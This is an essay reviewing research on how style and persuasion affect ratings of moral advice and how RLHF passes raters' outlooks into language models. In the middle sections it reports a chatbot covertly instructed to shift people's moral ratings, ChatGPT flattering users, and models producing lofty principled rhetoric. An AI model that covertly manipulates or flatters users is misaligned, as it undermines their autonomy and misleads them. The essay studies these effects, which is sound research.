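Raters usually judge values as someone has worded them in a card, an argument or a story. A rater who calls independent judgment wiser than obedience may be responding to the values, or she may just like the phrase "honouring your inner compass" better than "doing as you're told". If wording has a large effect, raters could agree closely because they have similar taste in prose.

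### Statements that sound lofty and mean nothing

Someone could try to fake a high score on the Defining Issues Test (DIT) by picking whatever sounds most learned. To catch such people, each dilemma includes statements in lofty, complicated language that mean almost nothing, according to the University of Alabama. An invented example for the dilemma about Heinz and the stolen drug might be "Does the totality of a moral life transcend its own conclusion?"

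The trap works because the genuine statements are only fragments of arguments. If a participant can't fill in the rest, a meaningless statement can look as impressive to her as a genuine one about due process, and she will sometimes rank it highly.

Suppose each of the six dilemmas offered three post-conventional statements and one meaningless one, and a participant ranked them in random order because they all sounded equally good to her. The meaningless statements would get about 15 of her 60 ranking points and the post-conventional ones about 45, giving her a P score of about 75%. Without a check on the meaningless statements, she would look exceptionally mature.

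The university gives no figure for how often these statements flag someone. A low figure would be hard to interpret, because people may reject meaningless statements but still choose by sound among those that make sense. A rater can understand two values and still favor the one with the more elegant description. Researchers who use values cards could add a few meaningless cards as a similar check, but they would need other evidence to detect this effect.

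### When the source is hidden

Language models write fluent moral prose, so comparing their answers with people's gives some evidence of what raters reward. The first comparisons used models now several generations old. In *ChatGPT's advice is perceived as better than that of professional advice columnists*, Howe, Fay and colleagues (2023) showed each of 404 people a reader's question with two replies, one from a newspaper's advice columnist and one from ChatGPT. The participants rated ChatGPT's advice as more balanced, complete and empathetic.

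In *Attributions toward Artificial Agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024) asked 68 philosophy undergraduates why each of ten acts was or was not wrong, and two trained raters picked the best answers. GPT-4 answered the same questions, and the researchers kept its first attempt at each. Then 286 American adults compared the student and GPT-4 answers in pairs, without knowing that any came from AI. When asked afterwards who had written the answers, only seven guessed that a machine was involved.

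For each quality, Aharoni and colleagues took the number of pairs, out of ten, in which a participant favored GPT-4 and subtracted the number in which they favored the student. GPT-4's average lead was 3.0 pairs for intelligence, 2.4 for rationality, 2.1 for agreement and 1.2 for virtue, with no lead for compassion. Its lead was largest for the qualities that polished writing is most likely to suggest.

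One pair of answers concerned a man who holds up a passer-by at gunpoint to get money for drugs. The student wrote that the robber had hurt an innocent man and robbed a hard-working person to feed his addiction. GPT-4 wrote that he had violated the victim's "right to safety and personal autonomy". Both answers condemn the robbery for similar reasons, so preferring GPT-4's answer hardly shows a preference for its values.

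GPT-4's answers were about a quarter longer than the human ones, even after the researchers told it to be brief. When participants learned that a computer had written one answer in each pair, 80% of them correctly identified it more than half the time. They most often mentioned word choice and length as clues. *Attributions toward Artificial Agents* drew a published reply whose title states the objection: *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs* (2025). But the fact that participants noticed GPT-4's style doesn't show that they rated its answers higher because of it.

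*A moral Turing test* (Garcia, Qian and Palminteri, 2026) found little evidence that style directly affects whether people agree with a moral answer, although it used models from the old GPT-3.5 family. In the experiment, 153 people read answers to dilemmas, guessed whether a person or an AI had written each one, and said whether they agreed with it. Length, typing errors and first-person pronouns affected their guesses but did not in themselves predict agreement. Participants agreed less with answers they believed came from AI, so style seems to have affected agreement mainly by influencing their guesses.

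Participants did agree more with the AI answers in the most harrowing dilemmas, such as whether to push someone off a footbridge to save five others. But in those dilemmas the newer of the two models was less willing than people were to sacrifice someone, and participants tended to disagree with cost-benefit reasoning, so they may simply have preferred the model's verdicts.

### Matching an expert's style

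*AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (Dillion, Mondal and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4o against a more demanding comparison than undergraduates, the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who writes the *New York Times* column "The Ethicist". According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*, 900 people rated advice on 50 dilemmas and found the model's more morally correct, trustworthy and thoughtful, but not significantly more nuanced. Scientific American reported that the preprint said language models had "in some respects achieved human-level expertise in moral reasoning". That goes further than the ratings, which can show only *perceived* expertise, and the published title claims no more than that.

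In *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026) tried to match the style by giving GPT-4 one of Appiah's replies to imitate. GPT-4 then answered 20 other questions from his column. With the sources hidden, people rated GPT-4's advice and Appiah's as about equally useful. When they had to choose, they picked GPT-4's 57% of the time in a pilot study and 53.7% in the main experiment. The pilot also included clergy and academics who specialise in ethics. Only 11 of these experts made direct choices, and they picked GPT-4's advice 55.5% of the time.

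The advantage is small when the styles are similar. This fits the idea that style explains part of the larger preferences in other studies, though those studies also used different models and questions. Meincke and colleagues acknowledge that their participants judged the substance and the writing together.

They also tested the effect of naming the source. Participants who saw the same advice with its sources labelled chose GPT-4's advice 46.8% of the time, about seven percentage points less often than those who saw no labels. Among people who had to choose an adviser before seeing any advice, only 27.4% chose AI, although they were answering a slightly different question.

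Impressive general statements did not always make advice more popular. In four dilemmas, including one about moving someone's unattended beach gear, GPT-4 was less popular with people who had read its advice than with people who had not. Its advice was more abstract than Appiah's, which told the reader clearly what to do.

### Much better ratings, similar advice

In the most recent comparison, participants talked with an adviser instead of reading a reply. Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, offered people a chance to win £97 and asked how much of it they would give to a malaria charity. Before deciding, some discussed the choice with ChatGPT-5.5, some discussed it with another participant, and some had no discussion. The researchers truthfully told participants whether their adviser was an AI or a person, but only 64% of those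 advised by a person believed it.

People rated ChatGPT as far more rational than human advisers. With a difference that large, if we picked one person advised by ChatGPT and one advised by a human at random, the person advised by ChatGPT would rate their adviser as more rational about 76% of the time. Yet when advisers suggested a sum, the amounts were similar, averaging £36.70 from ChatGPT and £35.90 from humans. People donated an average of £25.80 after talking with ChatGPT, £28.30 after talking with a person and £30.40 without advice, but these differences were not statistically significant.

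So people gave very different ratings to advisers who recommended nearly the same thing. Some of the gap may come from length, since ChatGPT wrote 525 words per conversation and human advisers about 65. Flattery may have helped too, because ChatGPT affirmed what the person was doing in 87% of conversations and human advisers in 47%. But ChatGPT also gave more facts about the charity and explained its recommendations more often, which a reasonable person would value. The donations also suggest that people don't necessarily act on advice they rate as excellent.

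### Thirteen models that talk about principles

If raters reward the language of principle, models trained on their preferences will learn to use it. Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, argue that this has happened. They gave 13 language models six dilemmas, about Heinz, a runaway trolley, a lifeboat, a doctor who must decide whether to tell the truth, stolen food and a broken promise. Each model answered each dilemma several times, either directly, after being told to reason step by step, or in the role of a moral philosopher. Another language model then assigned each of the more than 600 answers to one of Kohlberg's stages.

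| Stage | Models' answers | People, approximately |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 5% |
| 2 | 1% | 10% |
| 3 | 3% | 15% |
| 4 | 10% | 50% |
| 5 | 55% | 15% |
| 6 | 31% | 5% |

Stages 5 and 6 thus account for 86% of the models' answers. The appendix's breakdown by model implies a figure of about 98%, because only two models in it gave any answers below stage 5. Even the smallest model, with 8 billion parameters, averaged 5.17. The averages for the six dilemmas ranged from 5.28 to 5.61, and having the models play a philosopher made no significant difference.

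Kasat and colleagues call this "moral ventriloquism". They argue that training rewards answers that mention rights, universal principles and avoiding harm, so models learn to produce such answers without the development that these answers reflect in people. As further evidence, they report that some models gave stage 5 or 6 reasons for choices more typical of stages 3 and 4. The mismatch was largest in GPT-OSS-120B, Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3-80B, and smallest in two large models trained for reasoning.

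This mismatch is weaker evidence than it seems, because Kohlberg scored people's reasons, not their verdicts. Kasat and colleagues treat breaking the rule as the choice that fits post-conventional reasoning, but a model could follow the rule for a post-conventional reason, such as that a doctor must tell the truth because patients have a right to know. Nearly all the models followed the rule in the doctor dilemma and broke it in the trolley, food and promise dilemmas, so their choices seem to depend mostly on the case.

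The explanation from training is plausible, but the study doesn't test it well. Kasat and colleagues point to a model tuned for programming, Qwen3-30B Coder, which they say had less training on moral answers and scored lower. It did use fewer moral words, but its average stage was 5.33, higher than six of the other models. One of those six was Qwen3-32B, a general model of similar size from the same developer, which averaged 5.00. A better test would score the same model before and after training on human preferences. If it reached the high stages before that training, it could have learned them from the many philosophy texts and sample answers about Heinz in its training data.

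The scoring is another weak point. Kasat and colleagues compared three models as scorers (GPT-4, Claude Sonnet and Llama-3). Developers had trained all three to give answers that people approve of, so the models may overrate the vocabulary in question. Their average scores were close, at 5.42, 5.47 and 5.35, but scorers with similar averages can still disagree about individual answers. The researchers acknowledge that people still need to check the scores. Their appendix also reports conflicting results on whether style mattered, since complex sentences predict a higher stage in one analysis but not in another.

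The human percentages are rough too, partly because one of their sources is the Moral Machine experiment, in which people chose whom a self-driving car should spare in a crash. It did not measure Kohlberg's stages. Still, better figures would do little to close the gap, because stage 5 never became common among the people Kohlberg followed for two decades.

Even a small model can now write prose that sounds like stage 5 about almost any dilemma. Researchers who use models to write arguments, values cards or stories should expect all of these texts to sound mature, including those on the less wise side.

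### Five minutes with a chatbot

*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether skilful conversation can change a moral judgment that someone has already made. The participants, 53 young adults in Hong Kong, rated how immoral eight acts were on a scale from 1 to 9. In one act, which is close to the career chooser's situation, a father requires his son to become an airline pilot like him.

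After each rating, the participant talked with a chatbot for five minutes and then rated the act again. In four of the eight conversations, the chatbot had secret instructions to lower any rating above 5 and raise any rating below 5. In the other four, it chatted about neutral topics, such as whether the participant preferred dogs or cats. About two weeks later, 47 participants rated the acts once more.

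| Conversation | Before | Right after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot argued for a stricter judgment (26 people) | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Chatbot argued for a more lenient judgment (47 people) | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
| Neutral topic (47 people) | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |

The researchers report standardised effects of 0.74 to 1.58 right after the conversation and say the effects grew over the two weeks, to as much as 2.07 in the abstract and 2.27 in the results. These figures look inflated. Dividing each change by the average spread of the two sets of ratings gives about 0.95 at both times for the stricter judgments, and about 0.6 at first and 0.7 two weeks later for the lenient ones. None of the changes between the second and third ratings was statistically significant.

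People who give an extreme rating also tend to move towards the middle when asked again, and the chatbot always pushed in that direction. Teng and colleagues checked for this using acts that participants had rated equally high or low before a neutral conversation. Those ratings did not change significantly right away, so the immediate effect of persuasion seems real. But after two weeks the high ratings had fallen too, so part of the lasting shift towards leniency would probably have happened without persuasion.

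Five minutes of thinking about an act could also change someone's mind, and the experiment doesn't rule that out because the neutral conversations were about other topics. The chatbot was told to raise relevant points, such as irreversible harm when it argued for strictness and pressure on the wrongdoer when it argued for leniency. Someone who had condemned the pilot's father outright might reasonably soften after considering his motives. The experiment also doesn't show that the same person could be talked into either verdict on the same act, because the direction of the chatbot's argument depended on the person's starting view.

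Advice may not need reasons to influence moral judgments. In *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025), participants received advice about sacrificing one person to save five, and it influenced their judgments even when it came without an argument.

Asking raters whether a story has swayed them is unlikely to help. Teng's participants found the persuasive chatbot no more convincing than the one that talked about pets. The researchers conclude that the participants were unaware of the influence, but did not ask them about it directly.

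A persuasive story could sway people's judgments of which value is wiser if they give their verdict only after reading it, as raters did in the moral graph experiment, where GPT-4 wrote the stories. Suppose people's leanings follow a bell curve, and 30% would call a change wiser before reading anything. If a story moved them as much as the chatbot moved people towards leniency, about 0.6 of a standard deviation, the share would rise to a majority of about 53%. A short story may well be less persuasive than a conversation tailored to the reader. But the raters in the moral graph experiment gave no verdict beforehand, so nobody can tell how far the stories moved them.

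### Equally polished stories in both directions

Researchers could measure this by pairing each story with a reversed one. For the career chooser, one narrator would move from obeying her parents to weighing their wishes, and the other would make the opposite change. The stories would have the same length, the same number of reasons and equally happy endings. A separate group would rate only the writing, and the researchers would revise the stories until both versions received similar ratings. Each rater in the main study would then read one randomly chosen story and say whether the narrator had grown wiser.

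| Obeying to weighing: "wiser" | Weighing to obeying: "wiser" | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 15% | Raters are responding mostly to the values |
| 80% | 75% | Raters approve of almost any well-told change |
| 80% | 45% | Raters favor weighing, but the storytelling also wins votes |

A researcher who tested only the first direction would report 80% in all three cases.

Researchers could also write each story in a plain version, with the same events and reasons. They could then measure the effect of style by comparing the plain and polished versions, and the effect of the values by comparing the two directions. They would need about 135 people per version, or about 540 for all four versions of a single pair of values, to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 65% to 80% in one direction. That is more people than took part in the whole moral graph experiment.

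Raters could approve of the change in both directions without being gullible. A woman who used to ignore everyone's advice might grow wiser by deferring to her parents for once, and a woman who had never decided anything for herself might grow wiser by going against them. The two narrators should therefore have the same history, parents and job offers, so that only the change of value differs. A third group could read both stories before answering, which would be closer to how people usually think about such a choice, when they know a sister who obeyed and a friend who did not.

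## Do models trained on such judgments take on the raters' outlook?

If a panel's judgment of which value is wiser or more mature depends on who sits on the panel, a developer who trains a model on that judgment may pass the panel's outlook on to the model's users. How much of that outlook the model takes on depends on how training turns judgments into behavior and on what the model had already learned.

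### From verdicts to a score

Developers first pretrain a model to predict text from a vast collection of documents, then usually fine-tune it to imitate sample answers. After that, many use reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a reward model based on raters' comparisons guides further training.

Reward models commonly use the Bradley–Terry model, the same tool that turns pairwise choices into a scale in other research. If r stands for an answer's score, the formula that Elle (2025) gives in *Reward Model Perspectives* amounts to

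P(X preferred to Y) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_X − r_Y))

Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the raters' choices as closely as possible. A gap of 0 predicts an even split, and a gap of 2.2 predicts that nine raters in ten will choose X.

Suppose raters judge which is wiser, X ("weigh my parents' wishes with my own judgment") or Y ("do what my parents wish"). Group A makes up 70% of the raters, and 90% of it chooses X. Group B makes up the other 30%, and 90% of it chooses Y. The pooled share for X is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.66, which the reward model fits by scoring X higher than Y by ln(0.66/0.34) ≈ 0.66. If the model were trained on only one group, it would score that group's majority choice 2.2 higher than the alternative. If the groups were the same size, X and Y would score the same.

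Group B's votes make the gap smaller, but the scores don't show that one group favours the other value. The same 0.66 would result if everyone leaned slightly towards X. A gap of zero could come from people who find the two values equally wise or from two camps that almost completely disagree.

### From a score to an answer

Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, give the formula that links scores to behavior. Developers normally reward high scores while penalising the model for moving too far from where it started. In theory, the result is

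new probability of an answer = old probability × e^(β × score) / Z

where β is how hard training pushes towards high scores, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Real training only approximates this.

Suppose each of a model's answers to the person choosing a career favors either X or Y. The table shows how often the answers would favor X after training.

| Raters and training | Model that began at 50% for X | Model that began at 10% for X |
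|---|---|---|
| 70% group A, gentle push (β = 1) | 66% | 18% |
| 70% group A, hard push (β = 5) | 96% | 75% |
| Equal groups, any push | 50% | 10% |

When 66% of the votes favor X, strong training leads the model that began at 50% to favor X almost every time, more consistently than even group A does. When the raters are evenly split, their votes don't change the model's existing leaning.

Finished models do seem to understate how much people disagree. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (Russo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) compared language models' verdicts with those of commenters on 1,618 dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. The models came close to the human split when most commenters agreed. When commenters were almost evenly divided, the share of "acceptable" verdicts from GPT models differed from the human share by about 34 percentage points on average,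 often because a model kept giving the same verdict. This fits the arithmetic above, but the researchers tested only finished models, so an earlier stage of training could also be responsible.

### Delphi's borrowed morals

An early model trained directly on moral judgments had this problem. In 2021, Liwei Jiang, Jena Hwang and colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI released Delphi, which they described in *Can Machines Learn Morality?* They trained it on about 1.7 million moral judgments, largely from American crowdworkers. Delphi could take context into account. For example, it answered that killing a bear is wrong but that killing one to save your child is okay. But it gave only one verdict per question, no matter how divided people might be.

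Delphi could also compare two items, and an early version ranked being a white man as more morally acceptable than being a black woman. This ranking is unlikely to have come from the crowdworkers, who had mostly judged everyday actions. It more plausibly came from the text used to train the underlying model. Critics could therefore fairly object both that Delphi presented one country's morals as everyone's and that some of its answers reflected nobody's considered judgment. Delphi's answers alone are not enough to test either objection.

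### Changing who the raters are

To measure the raters' influence, researchers have to change the raters and keep everything else the same. Ali, Zhao and colleagues did this in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (2026), with 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. Each person rated five responses to prompts about gender, and some of the prompts were openly abusive. The responses came from a model without safety training, so many were crude or sexist. Participants used a five-point scale to show how strongly they agreed that a response was toxic, emotionally aware, sensitive, helpful or stereotyped.

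The groups rated responses somewhat differently. Men had 18% lower odds than women of giving a higher toxicity rating, so if half of the women called a response toxic, about 45% of the men would. Black participants had 44% higher odds than White participants of giving a higher rating for emotional awareness. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (2025), the extended version of the paper, reports that conservatives had 27% higher odds than liberals of doing so.

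The researchers then trained seven small models (1 to 14 billion parameters) on equal numbers of ratings from each of two groups at a time. They used direct preference optimization (DPO), which applies the Bradley–Terry formula directly to the language model, without a separate reward model. Another model, GPT-4o-mini, scored the trained models' answers from 0 to 1.

| Models compared | Quality scored | Difference |
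|---|---|---|
| Trained on liberals minus trained on conservatives | Emotional awareness | +0.049 |
| Trained on White raters minus trained on Black raters | Emotional awareness | +0.046 |
| Trained on women minus trained on men | Toxicity | −0.035 |

All three differences were statistically significant. GPT-4o-mini marked each answer as emotionally aware or not, so the models trained on liberals' ratings gave about five more aware answers in every hundred. Models trained on different groups' ratings did not differ significantly on the quality they had not been trained on. For example, the models trained on women's toxicity ratings were about as emotionally aware as those trained on men's.

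This is good evidence that changing the raters can change a model's behavior, but weaker evidence that the models took on the raters' outlook. Conservatives had given the original responses higher marks for emotional awareness, yet the models trained on their ratings scored lower. This can happen because DPO learns from which response got the higher rating, so a general tendency to give high marks need not carry over. The scores may also be lower because GPT-4o-mini's scoring of emotional awareness is closer to how liberals would score it than to how conservatives would. To check, the researchers could have asked new groups of liberals and conservatives to rate both sets of models. If each group preferred the models trained on its own side's ratings, those models would have picked up some of its outlook.

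The results are also less reliable than the number of models suggests. The sample had only 208 conservatives and 138 Black participants, and all seven models apparently learned from the same ratings, so an unusual set of participants would have skewed all seven in the same direction.

The training method mattered more than which group's ratings were used. Ali and colleagues used the same participants' ratings to train models on toxicity and emotional awareness together with two methods. DPO reduced toxicity by 0.159. Another method, which generates several answers to a prompt and reinforces those with above-average rewards, reduced it by 0.020. The difference is about four times the gap between the models trained on women's and men's ratings.

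### Five ways to handle disagreement

On average, about three people rated each response, and they gave different ratings 85% of the time. Agreement on toxicity was modest even within groups, with Krippendorff's alpha between 0.33 and 0.44. Ali and colleagues tried five ways of handling the disagreement and measured how much each reduced toxicity compared with an untrained model.

| Treatment of disagreement | Ratings used per response | Change in toxicity |
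|---|---|---|
| Keep every rating | About three | −0.242 |
| Average the ratings | One | −0.229 |
| Take the majority rating | One | −0.158 |
| Pick one rater's rating | One | −0.146 |
| Keep only unanimous responses | One, for about 15% of responses | −0.039 |

Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement carries useful information and that majority voting suppresses minority views. Averaging did clearly better than majority voting, even though both methods used one combined rating per response, which supports the first point. If only one of three raters finds a response extremely toxic, her rating affects the average but not the majority vote.

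The other comparisons are harder to interpret. Keeping every rating gave the models about three times as much data as majority voting. Majority voting did little better than picking one rater, perhaps because three people using a five-point scale often give three different ratings, and the researchers broke ties at random. The unanimous set left out about 85% of the responses, so the models trained on it may have done poorly mostly because they had so little data.

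Keeping every rating also doesn't keep the groups separate. All the ratings went into one model, which learned a single tendency from them, as the reward model does with groups A and B. The outcome was lower toxicity, which most developers want whatever their raters think. There is no such agreed target for the career chooser, so a larger change in the model would not necessarily be better.

### Raters who accept several answers, and raters who are worn out

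The way researchers ask for a judgment can make one answer seem best when raters find several acceptable. In *Hidden Consensus* (2026), Chua, Lee and colleagues let 20 Malaysians accept as many of three answers as they liked. The 107 prompts concerned local matters, such as whether to use Malay in a private company. Three people judged each prompt, and for 79% of the prompts at least two answers had majority support. Keeping only the most popular answer would have discarded the others.

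The 79% figure can't show that participants shared a considered view of the discarded answers, although some of their written reasons suggest they did. Participants accepted about 65% of all the answers they saw. If they had accepted answers at random at that rate, about 80% of prompts would still have had two or more answers with majority support. A Bradley–Terry reward model would also do better than keeping a single winner, because it gives similar scores to answers that are about equally popular. But the basic criticism is sound. Someone who thinks the career chooser could wisely take either course can't say so if she must pick one, and the data will record a preference.

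Raters' judgments may also change as they work. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) suggests that people who label distressing material for long periods may start to reward different answers, such as ones that offer immediate, strong emotional validation. The paper includes a plan for testing this hypothesis but has no data yet. The arithmetic is the same as for the two groups. Suppose raters call X wiser 90% of the time when rested and 50% of the time when exhausted, and they make 40% of their judgments while exhausted. The pooled share is 74%, and the gap falls from 2.2 to about 1.0. Adding raters wouldn't help if they all worked the same shifts, because they would err in the same direction.

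### What the model preferred before anyone rated it

Christian and colleagues reversed Ali's experiment, keeping the raters' data the same and changing the underlying model. A reward model usually starts as a language model, and they suspected that it keeps some of that model's leanings. In earlier work, they had used two reward models to score answers to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The same developer had trained both on the same preference data. The one built on Google's Gemma scored variations of "Love" highest, and the one built on Meta's Llama scored variations of "Freedom" highest.

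The difference held across ten reward models and 54 versions of the question. Models built on Llama gave relatively higher scores to words about agency, such as "success" and "skills", and those built on Gemma to words about communion, such as "family" and "friends". Even the Llama models had more words about communion than about agency in their top ten. The researchers found the same pattern in the pretrained models, before any raters were involved.

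They then trained their own pairs of reward models on identical data. The gap narrowed with more data and largely disappeared after roughly 100,000 comparisons, but it remained at that point with a third model family, Qwen. It also remained in two reward models that other researchers had trained on more than 630,000 comparisons, possibly because their method was designed to preserve more of the original model.

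Agency and communion are close to the values a person choosing a career has to weigh. The moral graph experiment collected only about 1,500 votes on which value was wiser. If a reward model were trained on those votes alone, how it ranks family and independence might depend more on Google's or Meta's choice of training text than on the 500 Americans' judgments. The comparison is rough, because a model may learn more from a vote between two carefully described values than from an ordinary preference.

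Some evidence supports that possibility. *Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) tracked the positions models took on topics such as immigration and abortion at many points during training. The largest changes came when the models learned to imitate sample answers. One Llama model became 38 percentage points more neutral about immigration after training on real conversations with ChatGPT, and it reached that level in the first tenth of the training. The model was copying ChatGPT's manner, and no rater had expressed a view about immigration.

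Ordinary preference data usually changed the models' positions less, because the preferred and rejected answers tended to express similar values, though one method still raised support on climate change by 27 points. When the researchers built pairs of answers that clearly differed in values, training reshaped the models' positions, and how much depended on the method. Wiser-than judgments also compare differing values, so they would probably pass on more of the raters' outlook than the same number of ordinary preferences.

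Elle's study shows how hard it is to trace a finished reward model's slant to its source. Elle compared how seven reward models scored answers to American opinion surveys with how 60 demographic groups answered them. The models differed a lot in how well they matched people in general, but ranking the groups by how closely each model matched them gave similar orders (average correlation 0.67). The models came closest to people from the South and people with less education, and were further from some religious groups and people with strong political views.

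This could mean that the models learned from similar people or similar text. It could also be partly an effect of the measure. A reward model that scores all the answers to a question about equally will look closest to the most evenly divided group, which is rarely people with strong political views.

### Advice for a student who hates her degree

The same difficulty affects the best-known complaint about models' values, that they push everyone towards Western individualism. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?*, gave ten dilemmas to Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which newer models have since replaced. In one dilemma, very close to the career chooser's, a student is failing a degree that her parents chose and went into debt for, and she wants to leave it for work she loves. The prompts presented the person as coming from one of ten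 countries, through the language used, a statement such as "I am from India", or both.

Two other models scored the 840 answers from 1 (collectivist) to 5 (individualist), and Jeripity Venkata compared the scores with World Values Survey responses from each country. On average, the advice was 0.76 points more individualist than the survey responses. The gap was largest for Nigeria, at 1.85 points. However, the models giving the advice treated Japanese users as more group-minded than the survey suggests they are.

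The size of the gap is unreliable. For the student's dilemma, the survey figure is exactly 1.00 for China and exactly 5.00 for Mexico. If those were the ends of the scale, as the paper says, everyone surveyed in China would have had to give one extreme answer and everyone surveyed in Mexico the other. Also, the survey question was about respect for authority in general, while the student says that she hates her course and feels "suffocated every day". Plenty of parents in Lagos who believe in obedience might tell her to leave. Without asking people in each country what they would advise, we can't know how far the models' advice differs from theirs.

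Even if the slant is as large as reported, the audit can't identify its cause. Jeripity Venkata suggests several. English-language self-help books and advice forums may favor independence. Raters may come mostly from individualist countries, and users in those countries may reinforce answers that favor independence by rewarding them. Anthropic also trains Claude on written principles, which the paper describes as favoring autonomy. Claude and GPT-5.4 had almost identical gaps (0.89 and 0.92) although their developers wrote different instructions. This is slight evidence that Anthropic's principles aren't the main cause, but OpenAI may have written similar principles, hired similar raters and used much of the same text.

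Russo and colleagues found that autonomy made up 22.3% of the values that models mentioned when they explained their verdicts, compared with 5.5% of those that people mentioned. The cause of this difference is also unclear. The high moral stages that models' answers reach could likewise come from raters or from philosophy texts.

To separate the causes, researchers need experiments that change one thing at a time. Ali and colleagues changed the raters, Christian and colleagues changed the underlying model, and Bhatia and colleagues changed the sample answers. Each change made a difference. To test the effect of a developer's instructions, researchers could train two copies of a model with the same text and raters but different written principles, then give both the student's dilemma.

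### Has anyone tried this with wiser-than judgments?

Nobody appears to have trained a model on people's judgments of which value is wiser and then tested whether it favors one group's outlook. The evidence above comes from ratings of other qualities, such as toxicity and helpfulness, so it can only suggest how such a model would turn out.

The closest model is the Meaning Alignment Institute's *WiseLLama-8B*, released in 2024 by two of the moral graph's designers. They fine-tuned a Llama model with 8 billion parameters to give better responses to harmful, painful or exploratory questions. To make the training data, they used a series of prompts to have a language model work out what was worth attending to in each situation, then write a response. WiseLLama also marks the parts of its responses that reflect each consideration. Because the training data were synthetic, WiseLLama can't have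 taken on the outlook of a panel of raters, though it may have taken on that of the model that wrote the data. Its developers published no paper about it, and their description of the model reports no test for group bias.

Klingefjord and colleagues proposed two ways to train a model on the moral graph. In one, software would find the highest-ranked value for the situation, and people or a model would rate how well each answer follows it. In the other, developers would write an answer for each relevant value and train a reward model to prefer answers whose values rank higher in the graph. They say both ideas need more work.

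Both could weaken group B's influence further than ordinary pooling does. In the example, a 66% majority calls X wiser. If X then ranks above Y in the graph, the reward model would learn from pairs in which X always wins. Those pairs would not limit the reward gap to 0.66, so it would keep growing until some other part of the training limited it. The team's filter for contested arrows might remove the arrow between X and Y, since about a third of raters disagree. But PageRank gives every value a position, so X and Y could still be ranked through their links to other values.

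### What to do with a divided verdict

Developers could record each rater's group and train a separate reward model for each group. Groups A and B would then have gaps of 2.2 in opposite directions, and everyone could see the dispute. Someone would still have to decide which reward model to use for the career chooser. She may be struggling precisely because she doubts what her group thinks, so using her own group's model may not help her, even if it seems respectful. A person's group is also a poor guide to what she thinks. Ten percent of each group in the example disagrees with the rest, and members of the real groups in Ali's study agreed with each other much less than that.

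Adding labels only when the model is used doesn't seem to be enough. When Elle told reward models which group to answer for, their scores rarely moved closer to that group's opinions. A model may also respond to a label with an outdated stereotype, as in the advice for Japanese users.

A second approach is to have the model learn the disagreement itself, for example by predicting how each rater would answer or what share of people would choose each value. Ali and colleagues cite research on "jury learning", in which developers choose a jury of raters and the model predicts its verdict, which at least makes the choice of raters explicit. A model could also find the groups without being told about them, because people who side with group B on one pair of values will tend to side with it on others. That requires many judgments from each rater, but participants in the moral graph experiment judged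 only three stories each.

Russo and colleagues tested a version of this that needs no retraining. For each type of dilemma, they drew sets of values in proportion to how often people had mentioned them, and told the model to reason from those. This improved the match with human judgments by 64%. The method suits a model meant to describe what people think better than one meant to give advice. An adviser that copied the split in the example would randomly tell about one woman in three to obey her parents and the rest to use their own judgment. It would usually be better to tell each woman that people are divided, and why.

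The most cautious remedy is to leave contested pairs unranked, for instance by training only on pairs where a majority of each group agrees. Group B could then never be outvoted on a question that matters to it. But this leaves less data to train on, as the poor result for unanimous ratings suggests, and the remaining data will mostly cover easy questions.

If developers leave X and Y unranked, the model also keeps its old leaning, as it does when equal groups cancel out. A model built from Llama may favor freedom a little more, and one built from Gemma may favor love a little more. To avoid this, developers would need to train the model on what to do when people disagree. They could write answers that set out both courses fairly and, as Chua and colleagues did, ask members of each group whether the answers are acceptable instead of which is best. Someone in group B might well accept an answer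 that helps the career chooser understand what her parents fear and what she would be giving up either way, although he would never agree that X is wiser.

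## Would agreement show that one value is better?

Suppose researchers write two equally polished stories. In one, a woman stops simply obeying her parents about her career and starts weighing their wishes with her own judgment, and in the other she changes in the opposite direction. If 95% of a balanced panel thought she grew wiser in the first story, we could still ask whether they were right. In some societies, nearly everyone with a say accepted slavery. Agreement supports a value only if we have some reason to expect these people, judging in this way, to recognise the better one. Philosophers disagree about what that reason could be.

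### Mill's experienced judges

One answer comes from the English philosopher John Stuart Mill, in *Utilitarianism* (1861). Mill thought that nobody can directly prove what is good in itself. A doctor can show that a medicine is good because it restores health, but cannot prove in the same way that health is good. He also held that pleasure and freedom from pain are the only things good in themselves. He argued that pleasures differ in quality as well as amount, so poetry might still be worth more than a good dinner, and he proposed a test of quality.

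Mill holds that the better of two pleasures is the one that all or almost all people who have experienced both decidedly prefer, regardless of any feeling that they ought to prefer it. It is far superior if they would put up with more discontent to have it and would not give it up for any amount of the other pleasure. When experienced people disagree, Mill accepts the majority's verdict. Benjamin Gibbs (1986) notes in *Higher and Lower Pleasures* that Mill allows no other measure of a pleasure's quality, so nobody can check the verdict against anything else.

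Judges should have experienced both ways of living, because a woman who has always obeyed her parents can only guess what it is like to answer for her own decision. But Mill designed the test for pleasures, and it suits values less well. Many daughters who do as their parents wish would say they owe it to their parents. Mill's judges have to set that reason aside and compare only how satisfying the two ways of living are. If researchers let the judges keep that reason, the judges' preferences would partly express the moral view in dispute.

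### Who has lived by both values?

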